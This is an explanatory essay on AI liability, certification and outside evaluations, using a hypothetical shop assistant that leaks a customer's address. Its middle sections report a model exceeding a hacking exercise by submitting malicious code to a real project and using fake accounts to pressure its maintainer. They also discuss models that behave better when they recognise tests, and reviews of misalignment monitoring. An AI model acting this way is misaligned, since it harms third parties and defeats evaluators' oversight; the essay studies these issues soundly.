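Supporters of legal protection say that few companies will volunteer for a demanding audit if they get nothing in return. New York City provides some support for this view, since few employers there have published a bias audit, and the audits don't protect them from lawsuits. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". TechNet's complaint about incentives also suggests that the final law may attract few companies. Sellers apply for legal protection when it is available, as Evolv did under the SAFETY Act, although a federal designation is also useful in advertising.

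But the bill's history weakens the argument. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 813 in April 2025, when it offered their members nearly complete protection. They objected to its vague terms and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies, so they might have accepted a different bill with the same defence, but the protection was evidently not enough to win them over. Companies also buy certificates for other reasons, as American workplaces did with safety management. Freedman himself told Axios that AI certifiers would emerge whatever state legislatures did, though he thought they would work better if lawmakers set targets. States can also require audits, as Illinois has done for the largest developers.

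Protection may also attract riskier companies. Suppose certification costs $2 million, including the improvements that the certifier demands. A developer that expects $1 million in claims has no financial reason to apply for immunity, while one that expects $10 million does. This is good if the certifier makes the second developer fix its product, because improvements there prevent the most harm. If the certifier is lax, the developer simply pays $2 million to avoid $10 million in claims.

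The opposing claim is that protected companies stop looking for problems. It rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, from the negligence formula and from the Judiciary Committee, which cited no measurements. The closest evidence is the experiment in which regulatory approval made patients less inclined to seek a second opinion, but those patients had no immunity to gain. Nobody appears to have measured what immunity would add to this effect in real organisations.

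The argument about incentives is stronger for deployers than for developers. A developer has to satisfy the certifier before it gets any protection, which benefits the public if the certifier is strict. Under the March 2025 version, a hospital would have received the same protection just by buying the product. The final law still gives a hospital some reason to prefer a certified product, because the audit may help it in court, and the hospital keeps its reason to test the product on its own patients. Supporters of the earlier version could plausibly argue that protecting buyers increases demand for certified systems and so encourages developers to apply, but the final law also creates some of that demand.

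Ohio's drafters tried to keep companies looking for risks by removing the presumption from those that fail to report newly identified ones. This works if the certifier also requires active monitoring, since a company can't report a risk it has avoided identifying. The Texas defence gives companies a better incentive, because a company has to find its own violation before it can use the defence. A legislature that wanted to protect deployers could apply the same idea to injury claims, for example by protecting a hospital that tests its software on local patients and promptly acts on what it finds.

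## Outside evaluations of general-purpose AI models

A hospital that wants to test a nodule detector on its own patients knows what to test, because the detector does one job. The developer of a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT sells access to thousands of businesses, and each decides what the model will do and which data and tools it may use. Outside evaluators can't test all of those uses, and they rarely test the specific use that a given customer has chosen.

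Suppose an online furniture shop builds a customer service assistant on a general-purpose AI model to answer messages, look up orders and issue refunds. A man gives the assistant his former partner's name and email address and asks when "our sofa" will arrive. The assistant finds the order and tells him the delivery date and her new address. He goes there and injures her. She sues the shop, which replies that a government institute and an independent nonprofit had both evaluated the model, and that the developer holds a certificate for managing AI responsibly.

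The evaluators' findings could all be true and still be unrelated to the mistake. The model may have worked exactly as they expected, but the shop had given the assistant a tool that would fetch any order for anyone who knew a name and an email address.

### What each kind of evaluation covers

| Evaluation | What the evaluator examines | What the shop can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Test of dangerous capability | How far the model gets with tasks such as hacking or AI research | Whether the model could do great damage if it tried |
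| Review of the developer's risk report | Whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions about catastrophic risk | How far to trust the developer's argument |
| Audit of procedures | Whether the developer assigns responsibility, keeps records and handles complaints | Whether the developer is well organised |
| Test of the finished service | The model together with the shop's instructions, tools and customer data | How often the assistant gives an address to the wrong person |

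In a capability test, evaluators try to find the most that a model can do. Before the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR hoped to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities but could not, partly because the model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. METR also saw the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. The shop might treat that as a mild warning sign, since its assistant receives the rules about refunds and privacy as instructions. But METR did not measure how often a model breaks a shop's rules.

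The shop can measure this itself by having staff pose as 300 strangers, each trying to get somebody else's address. If none of them succeeds, the shop can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar attempts would, because if 1% did, 300 attempts in a row would fail only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If 2,000 strangers a year try something similar, there could still be up to 20 leaks, and some strangers will try things the staff did not think of.

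In this example, though, the first few attempts would have succeeded, and the shop would have seen that the problem was in the tool. It could then have changed the tool to return an order only to the customer who had logged in. The assistant can't reveal an address it can't read, however persuasive the man is and whichever model the shop uses. The shop would still have to repeat the rest of the test whenever the developer replaced the model, because a new version may treat the same instructions differently.

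### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Of the outside evaluations, a deployer could most easily mistake a review of a developer's risk report for a safety certificate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning pursuing aims or taking actions that their developer did not intend. Its reasons included that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that was already known or appeared only in certain situations.

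*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined that argument in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

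It matters a great deal to a deployer which of these reasons supports the conclusion. A finding that rests on limited capability can be correct when it is made, but it is out of date once the developer releases a much more capable model, whereas one that rests on good safeguards might last longer. A business that moved to a newer model in the autumn couldn't reasonably cite METR's agreement about July's models.

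The terms of the review also limit its weight. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing. METR changed some wording after hearing Anthropic's comments, but didn't change its conclusions. Unlike the weapon scanner tests, the review itself disclosed these terms, so readers can allow for them.

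METR had much more access for its next review, which concerned the risk that AI would take over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Outsiders still could not check much more than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A deployer that relies on such a review is therefore relying largely on METR's judgment, which may be sensible because METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic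 Risk Report*, on the February 2026 edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

None of this helps the furniture shop, because these reports deal with catastrophes rather than harms like a leaked address. They also deal mostly with what the models might do inside Anthropic. The August report's only claim about customers' use is that it is less likely than internal use to lead to a catastrophe and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm. A bank that let the same model run its payment systems unsupervised would have more reason to read METR's review, and should treat it as a warning.

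### When a model may know that it is being tested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it does this under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In July 2026 it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted, but called the incident serious.

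Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but the shop can't treat that as the chance that its own assistant will misbehave, because its assistant has a different task and keeps its safety filters. The figure is rough even for an identical exercise. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The incident does show that a capable model may cross a limit that its user took for granted, so a business that gives a model powerful tools needs to restrict the tools as well as the instructions.

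AISI then replayed the exercise in simulations to find out why the model had acted as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly, so a deployer can't avoid it just by changing supplier.

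Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the attacks became less frequent, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training may have improved the models, or they may have behaved well because they recognised a test.

If a model does better on tests because of its training, deployers should see the same improvement in use, but they may not if it does better because it recognises the tests. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. Evaluators will measure a failure rate of 2%, while deployers will face 10% if the model never mistakes real use for a test. In general, if such a model recognises a share *a* of the tests, its failure rate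 in use is the measured rate divided by (1 − *a*). Evaluators seldom know *a*, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

This is an unusual kind of distribution shift. A hospital can deal with the difference between adults and children by testing its detector on children. But a test that copies the deployer's setting in every detail the evaluators thought of may still differ in a way the model detects. Evaluators knew about the problem well before July. METR (2026) raised it in March, in a review of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described tests that AISI built to resemble real use, and still listed test awareness and the limited range of scenarios among their weaknesses.

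A test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since a model that believes no real people are involved may take risks it would otherwise avoid. A developer could then dismiss any bad result as play-acting. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to accept this excuse, and to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their advice fits the replays, in which information that the target was real made no difference. A deployer should therefore give a bad test result more weight than a clean one.

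Each week the shop can read a sample of the assistant's real conversations, which is evidence AISI lacks. These conversations show how the assistant responds to actual customers, whether or not the model treats the exchange as a test. Reading them takes staff time and some care with customers' privacy, but after a few months the shop would learn more about how its assistant behaves than it could from any laboratory's report.

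### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a scale that would let outsiders see how much an audit is worth. It applies to developers of the most capable ("frontier") models and has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What the auditors can do | Prospects, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Speak mainly about a particular system, leaning heavily on what the company tells them | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
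| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company more as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

So even the best audit a developer could have bought in early 2026 depended a good deal on the developer's honesty. A deployer can still give such audits some weight, much as American securities law lets underwriters rely on audited accounts until a warning sign appears. But a deployer that has heard of a specific problem with a model can't rely on an AAL-1 audit to dismiss it, because the auditors may have had no way to check for it.

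Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or people start to use it differently. Their most useful proposal for a court is that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when one of them fails. METR could have stated, for example, that its October conclusion would lapse when Anthropic started to use a model above a stated level of ability. A deployer could then look up whether a finding still stood on the day of an accident, and could hardly claim to have relied reasonably on one that had lapsed.

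They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want someone to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. An "auditor of auditors" would enforce standards, much as a public board has overseen the auditors of American companies since the Enron and WorldCom scandals. They recommend safe harbours for researchers and auditors who act in good faith, but not for deployers, and only if these leave no "liability gap". Some of the paper's many authors work for bodies that evaluate or insure AI systems, including METR and the AI Underwriting Company, and would gain from a larger market for audits. Their recommendations therefore deserve close examination, although they also place the best current work in their field at the lowest of four levels, which does little to promote it.

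### Who has to be audited

American lawmakers have begun to require audits of developers, or to propose it:

| Measure | Who | What outsiders do | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Independent audit every year | 2028 |
| White House accord, signed in September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, voluntarily | Audit by a firm the company hires | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |
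| FRONTIER Act, a bill of July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Yearly audit of whether the developer follows its own safety framework | A year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later |
| The same bill | Very large frontier developers | Licensed verifiers also assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | After the government has licensed verifiers |

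*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois statute as the first state law to require such audits. The dates for the accord come from *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), which also reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before they know what standards the auditors should apply.

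The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the most detailed of the three. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A model trained with less computing power is not a frontier model under the bill, however capable it is. A frontier developer counts as large if over three years it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The corresponding thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion and $10 billion.

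The additional assessment for the largest companies matters because a developer can easily pass an audit of whether it follows its own framework if that framework is undemanding. Licensed verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified fell short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The risk of losing their licence would discourage verifiers from leaving out bad news, which Gujarat's auditors had a reason to do because reporting it could lose them a client.

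The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without human oversight. Harm to the one woman whose address the shop gave away would fall below that threshold, so a verifier could do its job properly without considering cases like hers.

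None of the three measures appears to give deployers a defence. The accord is a voluntary promise by six developers, so it can't change what an injured person may claim from a shop. The bill's definitions and its rule on yearly audits place duties on developers and verifiers but do not protect their customers. A deployer can offer an audit as evidence that it chose its supplier with care, and California's new law treats a qualifying audit as relevant. That evidence would probably not help the shop much, because its mistake was connecting a good supplier's model to the wrong tool.

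A federal law might also block some of the state audits before they begin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft from Anthropic, a variation on the FRONTIER Act, that would have overridden a good deal of state law. Deployers therefore can't count on having audit reports from Illinois in 2028.

### Certificates for management systems and for agents

A business that wants a certificate it can show today has two main options. One is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, which covers an organisation's procedures. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between. The developer's certificate gives the shop no information about the assistant, but the shop could also seek its own. An auditor would then ask who had assessed the assistant's risks before launch, and answering that well might have led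 someone to notice the order tool. The auditor would not normally pose as a stranger and ask the assistant for an address. Three years is also a long time for a service whose underlying model may change several times a year.

AIUC-1, a standard from the AI Underwriting Company, comes closer to a test of the finished service. It applies to *AI agents*, systems that take actions such as issuing refunds as well as answering questions. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification combines a review of a company's controls with technical tests in which testers try to make the agent fail, for instance by leaking data. The certificate lasts a year, and the tests must be repeated at least every three months.

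Even this certificate covers only the agent the testers saw. If the shop buys a certified agent from a supplier and connects it to its own order database, nobody has tested that combination. This is much like turning on a cleared detector for children. The shop should therefore have the connected version tested before launch and ask the supplier which tools and data the agent could reach during the original tests.

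The company behind AIUC-1 also offers insurance for agents. This gives it a commercial reason to want strict tests, because agents that pass and later fail in use lead to claims. But it also earns more if more companies pass. Insurers in general are more wary. Some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject those requests quickly.

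A deployer can estimate what a certificate is worth by asking an insurer for quotes with and without it. Suppose the insurer puts the chance of a $1 million claim against the shop at 2% a year, an expected cost of $20,000. If it would take $8,000 off the premium for a certified agent, it thinks certification prevents about 40% of that cost. If it would take off nothing, a company with money at stake gives the certificate no weight, and the shop might spend the certification fee on testing its own service instead. Before asking for either quote, the shop should check whether its existing policy excludes harm caused by AI. If it does, the injured woman can collect only from the shop's own assets.
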